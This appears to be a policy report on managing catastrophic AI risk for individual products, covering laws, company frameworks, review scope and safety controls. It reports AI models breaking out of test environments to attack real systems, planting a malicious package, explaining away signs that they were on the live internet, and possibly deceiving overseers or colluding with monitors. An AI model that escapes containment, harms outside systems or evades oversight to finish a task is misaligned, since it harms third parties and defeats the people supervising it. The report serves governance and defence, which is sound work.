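# Managing Catastrophic AI Risk at the Level of the Individual Product: Controls, Risk Registers, Release Criteria and Responsibility

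## Catastrophic risk, AI products and the rules that now apply

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or very large economic damage. Companies and legislators worry mainly about AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a system or shut it down. Since 2023, developers of the most capable models ("frontier" models) have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they assess and limit these risks. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of this practice into legal duties.

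Frameworks and statutes deal mostly with models and whole companies. But customers buy products, and someone in the company has to decide which protections each product needs, what to record about it, what would delay its release, and who is responsible for it afterwards.

### What counts as catastrophic

The definition of catastrophic risk differs between laws and companies, and even between two documents from one company. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the most detailed definition. Its text, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come about through one of three kinds of model behavior: the model gives expert-level help with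 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage under the definition. The definition also excludes help that consists of information people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it, which matters here because nearly every AI product is such a combination.

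OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European law, sets nearly the same threshold as the statute. It counts more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident, but leaves out the serious injuries that the statute includes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money. An AI-run cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property and killed nobody would be a catastrophe under the 2026 document but would fall well short of one under the 2025 document.

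The older framework is not simply the laxer one. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and as including practices that go beyond current law. Both documents base their protections on what the model can do, so nobody has to forecast the damage first. The 2026 document's middle tier for biological and chemical threats repeats, nearly word for word, the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold, which the AI evaluation group METR quotes in its survey of such policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Both describe a model that gives people with basic technical training enough real help to create a known threat, so a model with that ability would cross both thresholds. The documents differ more in scope. For instance, the 2026 document has a category for harmful manipulation, which is not among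 the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories. A statement that a product "carries catastrophic risk" is therefore unclear unless it names the threshold.

### Model, product and company

A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. A product is a model offered to someone, together with its tools, permissions, protections, users and terms of access. A company may sell a dozen products built on one model. For example, the same model could run both a homework helper and an agent with administrator rights on a bank's servers. Its knowledge of computer security would be the same in both products, but the agent could do much more harm.

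Controls (technical or organisational measures that lower a risk and that someone can check) therefore often belong to the product, as do customer identity checks and lists of the network addresses an agent may contact. OpenAI accepts part of this in its framework. It commits to matching its measures to a model's "release and distribution strategy" as well as its capability, and for harmful manipulation it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing the model beforehand.

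The product owner is accountable for what a product does and when it ships. In Scrum, a common way of organising software teams, this is the one person who keeps the ordered list of work and decides which requests from customers, sales staff and engineers come next. In other companies a product manager or general manager does this job. The job does not ordinarily require knowledge of pathogens or of how models evade monitoring. But the product owner weighs features against deadlines every week, and a control that delays a launch or irritates customers has to compete with those features for a place on the list. Research on catastrophic risk can change what a company sells only if it affects the product owner's decisions.

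### From voluntary policies to law

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The reasoning was roughly that nobody could say in advance when a model would become dangerous, so a developer should describe the worrying levels of ability beforehand, test for them, and commit to stronger protections once a model reaches them. These levels are called capability thresholds. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later.

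By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. All twelve include protections for deployed models and some form of accountability. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The existence of a company's policy is therefore weak evidence that anything in it would stop a release.

California's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, have a means of emergency shutdown and face clearer legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed a compromise, SB 53, which requires transparency rather than imposing regulatory control, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts.

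### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It binds anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

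A large developer must write and publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, the protections it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

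All frontier developers, large or not, must report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who disclose serious dangers. This protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, so it would seem to include a product owner with that responsibility but might not include an engineer on the same team.

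Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" class, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to determine whether a company launches a product. It is also a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so it can now be penalized for breaking a promise it could once have dropped quietly. But the company still chooses what to promise, and it can write a framework vague enough to be hard to violate.

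Events in 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting duty. The statute covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have actually happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, though CalMatters' description of the duty omits this case. An AI agent can break out of a test environment and hack a website without meeting any of these conditions, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out and attacked outside systems that summer. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to bring such incidents under the law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the November recommendations include a state power to order an emergency shutdown, licensed auditors, and a 48-hour reporting deadline. None of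 these had become law by early December.

### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closely tracks SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act differs most from California's law in supervision. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), so the requirements may grow without another vote of the legislature. Illinois has a similar law.

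A federal statute could override all three, but Congress has not passed one. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these moves and points out that none is a statute.

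The most directly relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. A company planning a release for early 2027 has little reason to count on the state laws disappearing.

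### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on providers of the most advanced ones, who must address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, which binds providers whether or not they sign the code. Signatories commit to, among other things, defining measurable risk tiers, deciding before release whether a model's risk is acceptable, allocating responsibility for that risk within the company, and keeping their report on each model up to date.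 Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The duties on model providers began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large company, a fine of 3% of turnover would be far larger than any penalty in the American laws. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU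 AI Act Investigatory Powers*). These requests are a preliminary step, and it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the duties.

### What the published rules leave out

Companies write their frameworks for models and for themselves as organisations. NVIDIA is a partial exception because, as METR notes, its risk categories depend on intended use and level of autonomy as well as the model's capabilities. Laws also focus on models and organisations. As worded, SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantial modification of an existing one, but not for a new product on an unchanged model, even if the product gives the model tools it never had before. The EU's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems are closer to product-level rules, but they mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027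 and, for AI inside regulated goods, to August 2028.

Much of what happens inside product teams is not publicly documented. Outsiders can read the threshold that a company promises to test for, but they can rarely read the product team's risk register or learn who argued for a delay and was overruled.

An invented product can make the missing steps concrete, though it is not evidence of what any real company does. In this example, a large developer sells businesses a coding agent built on its own frontier model. A customer's engineer gives the agent a task in plain language, such as repairing a fault or updating an old library, and the agent works on it for hours with little supervision. It can read and change the customer's code, run commands and reach a network. The customer's administrators decide which code and network addresses it can access. The developer keeps logs and monitors them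 for misuse, and one of its product owners has a launch date to meet.

The same model could describe a cyberattack in a chat window, but as a coding agent it has the means to carry one out. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-out happened before any customer was involved, but it required the same two powers that the coding agent has by design. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the incident in November, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

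The law would treat the agent differently depending on who sold it. SB 53 applies directly to the imagined seller because it trained the model. In Europe, the AI Office would oversee both the model and the agent because the same provider built both. If another firm had rented access to the model and built an identical agent, that firm would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. The duties would stay with the company that trained the model, which might know very little about the commands and networks the other firm had let the model use.

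## Which products and changes need a review

Each review applies to a product in one particular configuration. Changing any part of that configuration, from the model version to the terms of access, produces something new, but a company can't run a full assessment for every small change, such as rewording a menu. It needs a rule for deciding which products and changes need a review, and a way to notice when an earlier review no longer holds.

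Safety frameworks often call this unit a "deployment". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for two documents about the deployments it covers. A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in that deployment, matches each to controls (OpenAI calls them "safeguards"), gives evidence of how well the controls work, and assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with them in place.

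The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with large-scale risks, applies to models, not to AI systems as such. But companies that sign it accept that an assessment should consider the software others may foreseeably build around a model and the computing power the model will have in use.

### Why a model's assessment does not settle the matter

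A product's safety depends partly on facts that can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's framework gives eight examples of claims that could support a Safeguards Report, and about half of them concern the product more than the model.

One example is the claim that a model cannot cause harm because it has no way to act. This could be true of a chat window but not of an agent that runs the same model. Tools can also affect which capability threshold a model reaches. OpenAI's highest threshold for biology includes a model that someone could connect to laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI's biological tests therefore cover tool use, such as ordering materials online, as well as the information a model can give.

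A company might also reasonably claim that the people with access to its research assistant will not misuse it, if it sells the assistant only to laboratories it has vetted. The claim would fail if the company then opened the assistant to anyone with a credit card, even though the model and its tools had not changed.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, lets the customer change the model's behavior after the developer has tested it. This may weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not the customer intends it. If the developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot watch for misuse there or close an account, so a safety argument that relies on monitoring no longer applies. OpenAI's framework adjusts the tests to the expected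 access, so if the company plans to release the weights, its testers should fine-tune the model too, since an attacker could.

### What OpenAI's testing scope covers

The scope rule in the Preparedness Framework has two parts. It covers a new or updated deployment if there is a plausible chance that the deployment will reach a capability threshold, and if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that go with that threshold. OpenAI gives four examples:

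- Every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company.
- Any agent that substantially advances what AI systems can do, including significant agents that only employees use.
- A significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the change means that an existing report no longer reasonably applies.
- A minor update or a distilled model (a smaller model that learns to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

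Including internal agents is important because an agent can do damage even if no customer uses it. An employee's agent may have access to the company's code and servers. Once a model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protections against misbehavior by the model itself before the company can use it internally at large scale.

The framework is less clear about whether a review covers the whole agent or only the model inside it. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to browse websites and carry out tasks for users, could come within the scope as either a new frontier model or an agentic system. The framework's thresholds describe what "the model" can do, while its duties apply to "covered systems" and "deployments". The distinction would matter most when the product next changed. For example, connecting the agent to a new outside service would change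 what OpenAI had approved if the approval covered the whole agent, but not if it covered only the model.

In all four examples, a review is due when the existing reports no longer cover the case. This saves a lot of work, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or tests because they can reuse earlier ones. But the rule depends on how people interpret words such as "plausible", "significant" and "reasonably". The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision on scope in unclear cases. The scope rule does not state who must recognize that a case is unclear and bring it to the group, and a product owner who thinks a feature is minor has no obvious reason to do so.

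Suppose the imagined coding agent's Safeguards Report relies on customers' administrators limiting the network addresses the agent can reach. The product team then proposes to let the agent open any web page so that it can read documentation. The team sees this as a small convenience, but it would remove a restriction on which the whole safety argument depends. A free trial with no identity check could be just as serious, because it would change who the users are. Support for another programming language would probably need no review, even though it would take far more engineering work than either change.

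### When an earlier review lapses

A review can also become out of date after release, even if no one launches a new product. Under the Code, a company must write a Model Report that explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework. These conditions are probably the most useful part of a Model Report for a product team, which can compare each proposed feature with them.

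Both documents call for an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, but they give different examples of such grounds. OpenAI limits its commitment to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

| Event | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model's capabilities change materially | The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially |
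| More tools or computing power | No example given | Both appear as examples |
| New uses and integrations | The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk | The model's use, or its integration into AI systems generally, changes materially |
| Incidents | A serious incident | A serious incident or near miss, involving this model or a similar one |
| New evidence | No example given | Developments cast serious doubt on earlier tests or greatly improve testing methods |

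Both lists consist of examples, so OpenAI could still reopen a review for a reason its own list omits. It has also signed the Code, so the Code's broader terms still apply to it despite its own narrower wording. But an employee who read only the company's document might conclude that a risky integration into a customer's system did not concern OpenAI, which would be wrong under the Code.

When a company deliberately changes a model, the European Commission's Code requires it to finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, such as an incident, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. The Code lists access to additional tools among the ways a model can change, which suggests that a company should finish the assessment before releasing a major new tool. However, the Code lists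 integrations separately, and it is debatable whether new software around a model is a change "to a model". The company need not repeat any parts of its earlier assessment that remain appropriate.

A signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It is exempt if the model has not changed since the last update, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is necessary, and adopts much the same exemptions.

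OpenAI's version of the first exemption is wider than the Code's because it requires only that the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's version also covers the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its surroundings let it do). If the coding agent gained the power to send email while the model stayed the same, its affordances would have changed but its capabilities arguably would not. OpenAI's wording would then allow the six-month update to be skipped, though the new feature might still count as a riskier integration and reopen the review.

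The exemption for a forthcoming model is weak in a different way, because the report on the new model may contain little about the old one, which may stay on sale for months. OpenAI's version also depends on a planned release, which can be delayed.

Full assessments are expensive, so both documents provide for lighter tests to help decide whether one is needed. The Code suggests running these after a set time or when, for example, a model gains users, computing power or affordances. OpenAI mentions running them when an updated model is released or there is reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. Automated tests could catch a series of small changes that nobody thought significant individually, but only if someone compares the results with the last full assessment and not just with the previous version.

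### Chat windows, distilled models and customers' products

Suppose a company that already sells a chat assistant wants to use the same model in a coding agent. The existing Capabilities Report may well still be usable. OpenAI designs its tests to approximate the most that an attacker could get out of a model, using the model's strongest settings and the best available supporting software, so the results should already reflect what the model can do with a command line. The Safeguards Report probably won't be usable, because it may rest on the assumption that the product cannot carry out an attack, or that a person reads each answer before acting on it, and neither is true of the agent. Moving from an agent to a chat assistant would usually take much less work, unless the chat assistant were open to a far wider public.

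It is harder to decide whether distilled models need a review. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when the company distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it found to be below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is usually sensible, since a smaller copy tends to be less capable than the original. But the company may not discover an "unexpectedly significant" gain unless it tests the model, and the framework requires its standard tests only for models that are already within scope. A light test of every distilled model would help the company detect such gains.

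The presumption does not extend to copies of a model that crossed the High threshold. Monitoring software that runs outside the model might work as well for the copy as for the original. But the copy might not fully retain the refusals that the original learned in training, so the old evidence about them would need checking.

A customer who builds on an API (an interface through which other companies' software can use a model) creates a product that the developer may never see. The customer can give the model access to a payment system, or remove a step in which an employee approves its actions, without any change to the developer's own deployment. The developer therefore has to review the API as a product and assume that some customers will build the riskiest things its terms and technical limits allow. Testing with the best supporting software helps, but OpenAI treats the result of any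 one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, partly because that software keeps improving. The Code requires the company to explain in its Model Report how it assumes others will integrate the model, so evidence that customers are doing something quite different is a reason to reopen the report.

### Models that run on other companies' systems

On 13 October 2026, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that developers cannot always withdraw a product if something goes wrong, although many safety arguments assume they can. The official listing for the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), names the executives as Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI and Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, who head their companies' policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

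A Polish news report, TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, describes their answers. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once if the British intelligence services or the UK's AI Security Institute warned it about a model, and could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their ability to switch a model off depends on who is providing it, because models can run on infrastructure their developers do not fully control.

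A developer could therefore have a reliable way to shut down a model it hosts itself, but a doubtful one when a cloud company hosts the same model. If a Safeguards Report relies on rapid withdrawal, a new hosting arrangement is a change in deployment conditions, and a reviewer would want to know who can stop the service, how quickly, and whether anyone has tried it. A contract can at least oblige a hosting company to act, but once the weights are public there may be nobody to ask to withdraw the model. The committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The review before the weights are released is thus the last one that can prevent anything, because a later review could change the report but not recall the copies.

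British law does not fill the gap. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee wants a new regulator that could suspend a service, but it would struggle to suspend a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

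### Test runs before release

The cases so far all involve products that someone intends to offer, but the tests developers run to check whether a model is safe to release can also do harm. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In each incident, the model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.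 The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

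A release review could not have covered these runs, because they were meant to supply evidence for it. They were also riskier in some ways than the products that customers receive. Anthropic had left off the usual protections against cyber misuse so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the protections on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The tested models had dangerous cyber abilities and had been told to attack something, and the misconfiguration gave them a route to real victims. Little besides the supposed isolation of the test environment was left to prevent harm.

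Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how the models behaved. It revised this view in September, after closer study showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. A check of the network settings would have prevented these incidents, but a reviewer should also assume that a model may use any route left open by mistake.

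Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a large security effort earlier that spring overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. By default, testers must now use a sealed environment and verify the seal before every evaluation. They must confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look outside the exercise. Their instructions must state which systems are off limits, and a monitor must be able to end a run that crosses those limits.

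The test environment cannot always be sealed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the testers to determine if they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets. The new conditions apply to partners who run cybersecurity tests in their own environments with reduced protections, not to customers who use models with the normal protections.

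## Turning a research finding into a control

Anthropic turned what it learned from its test incidents into conditions that an outside tester can meet or fail. Product teams have to do the same with research findings, many of which come from people who have never seen the product.

### From finding to control

The procedure for selecting safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the later part of turning a finding into a control. It starts from a capability threshold, which comes from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specified harm. The threat model draws on findings about what AI systems can do. Staff then identify the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment and match each one to specific safeguards, including any the company still has to build. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness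 and what level it must reach.

The table below applies the whole sequence to the invented coding agent. Only the finding and the threshold are real.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | Models under test attacked real organizations' systems to finish a task, after someone had left a network connection open |
| Threat model | An agent that cannot finish its task inside the customer's systems looks for a way to do so outside them, breaks into another organization and causes damage that spreads |
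| Capability threshold | OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, which includes automating entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Pathway to harm in this product | The agent can run commands and reach a network, and it works for hours with little supervision |
| Control | Software outside the model blocks every network address that the customer's administrators have not approved |
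| Measurement | The share of attempted connections to unapproved test addresses that the software blocks |
| Required level | All of them |

The required level is easy to state here because software can enforce a list of addresses exactly. It is much harder to set for most controls, which work only some of the time.

The product team can contribute most to working out the pathway, since it knows which commands the agent can run and who approves them. If the team went straight from the finding to a control, it might ask for a model that refuses all questions about computer security. That would frustrate customers who use the agent to repair security flaws and leave the network open. OpenAI observes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A homework helper with no tools might need no new control in response to the same finding.

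Breaking the pathway into small steps also helps, because a control can then interrupt it at any step. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organization SaferAI, recommends this method and borrows it from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields draw event trees, which run forward from a first failure to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. For the coding agent, one control could let it stop and report that a task is impossible before it looks for a way out. The model in Anthropic's fourth incident had been unable to abort its task. Other controls could block the agent's attempt to connect or alert a person to it.

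A product team can inherit a control that isn't tied to a capability threshold, because some findings never reach one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable and severe, goes beyond what people could do without frontier AI, and would cause harm that is immediate or can't feasibly be remedied. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit these criteria. It deals with persuasion through other rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

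A product owner who first hears about a required control a month before launch has few good options, so work on controls needs to start early. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before a formal decision that it has. Campos and colleagues would start even earlier, before the final training run, partly because some protections take a long time to build and partly because a team under pressure to meet a release date is more likely to compromise.

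### What each kind of control claims

OpenAI sorts safeguards by the claim they support. Three claims concern malicious users, and five concern a misaligned model that could carry out severe harm by itself, which for OpenAI includes a model that an attacker has subverted. The company has to show that each plausible known route to severe harm is covered by at least one claim. Most of the measures and tests below come from OpenAI's examples, with some adapted to a product such as the coding agent.

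| Claim | A measure in the product | A test of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users cannot get dangerous help from the model | The model refuses high-risk tasks | Experts try to obtain the help, and the company records the resources each success took |
| Usage monitoring: the company stops misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | A second model screens requests and answers, and passes doubtful cases to people | Testers plant examples of misuse and count how many the monitor catches and how long reviewers take |
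| Trust-based access: the people with access will not cause the harm | The company checks customers' identities before giving them the strongest capabilities | The company widens access in stages and looks for abuse at each stage |
| Limited autonomy: the model cannot carry out the harm unaided | None, because this is a fact about the model | The model attempts long tasks without human direction and fails |
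| Value alignment: the model avoids harm even without instructions | The developer trains the model on stated values and checks its behavior with the product's own tools | Testers create situations that might draw out harmful or deceptive behavior |
| Instruction alignment: the model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Standing instructions name the systems the agent must leave alone | The agent does realistic work at large scale, and any attempt to leave its container counts against the claim |
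| Oversight: people and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | A monitor watches the agent and sends risky actions to a person for approval | Testers run a deliberately hostile agent and count the harmful actions that the monitor misses |
| System design: the model has no means of causing the harm | The product limits the agent's network access, passwords and files | Testers attack the restrictions, and the model tries to get past a weaker version of them |

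Robustness testers record the resources they used because the number of successes depends on how long they kept trying. A product owner can learn much more from "one success in 400 hours of expert work" than from "one success", but the result still applies only to those experts and that version of the model.

OpenAI suggests testing monitors for recall, the share of real misuse that they catch, and precision, the share of their alarms that are correct. Precision can be very low even for a good monitor, because misuse is rare. Suppose the coding agent runs a million sessions a month and ten are malicious. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real, and reviewers would probably start to skim. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of sessions, there would be about 100 false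 alarms and nine real ones, which a small team could investigate properly. Whether monitoring works as a control therefore depends on both the software and how many reviewers the product owner can pay for.

The test for trust-based access is the weakest of the tests for safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups both as a safeguard and as the way to assess it. A company that relies on this test learns that it trusted the wrong customer only after the customer misuses the product, and only if its monitoring detects the misuse. The claim that trust-based access works therefore depends partly on the claim that monitoring works, and counting them as two separate protections would overstate the strength of the safety argument. Testers can check part of the access claim directly by trying to open accounts that the identity checks should block. OpenAI lists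 a similar test under monitoring.

Of the claims about a misaligned model, limited autonomy doesn't help the team with the coding agent, because customers buy the agent to work unaided. The team could make a person restart the agent every hour, but that would be oversight or system design rather than limited autonomy. Alignment is hard to rely on by itself, since checks before release can miss serious misbehavior, as Anthropic's did. Oversight and system design have an advantage because they could still work when the model behaves badly.

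OpenAI recognizes that a model might deceive its overseers or collude with the models that monitor it. If a model with High or Critical capabilities shows an ability or tendency to undermine safeguards, the argument for its safety must still hold. Relying on human approval also requires evidence that it works. Under OpenAI's standard, either the monitor blocks an action outright, or studies have shown that users with the relevant expertise understand its warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. For the coding agent, that would mean testing whether busy engineers read an approval request or just click "yes".

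In what OpenAI calls a "canary evaluation", the company tests the model against a weaker version of the restrictions, which gives a safety margin. If the model cannot get past the weaker version, the company has some reason to think the full version will hold. If it can, the company learns this before the full version fails. The less the two versions resemble each other, the less the result shows about the full version.

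OpenAI used to assess safeguards partly by repeating its dangerous-capability tests on the protected model, but now calls that approach flawed. It doesn't explain the flaw at length, but one problem is that a protected model may score badly because it refuses the test questions as worded. Such a score is weak evidence about what a determined user could get from the model.

### Containment, deployment and assurance measures

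Campos and colleagues classify these controls differently. Containment measures control access to the model, mainly through information security, and keep an agent from escaping. Deployment measures reduce the risks of using the model through input and output filters, safety training and customer checks. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm, for example by using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to detect deception.

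All three of OpenAI's claims about malicious users would count as deployment measures under this scheme. System design would mostly count as containment, as would the security controls OpenAI covers separately, such as multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure. Its alignment claims span two groups, because safety training is a deployment measure but convincing evidence that the training worked would be assurance.

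A product team could use both schemes. OpenAI's is better for finding gaps, since the team can take each pathway and ask which claim covers it. SaferAI's shows more clearly who does the work. The coding agent's owner can change the filters and customer checks, but the whole company is responsible for securing the model's weights, and the product team can only ask for evidence that this security is adequate.

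Assurance fits awkwardly with the other measures because examining a network's internal parts does not lower the risk by itself, though it may show whether another measure has done so. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring assurance by, for example, the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given accuracy, but a high percentage could still leave out the component that matters. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a process giving high assurance for large language models, and asked developers for credible plans to create one. Such a plan may be sensible research policy, but a product team should not record it as a control that is already working.

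### What makes a control auditable

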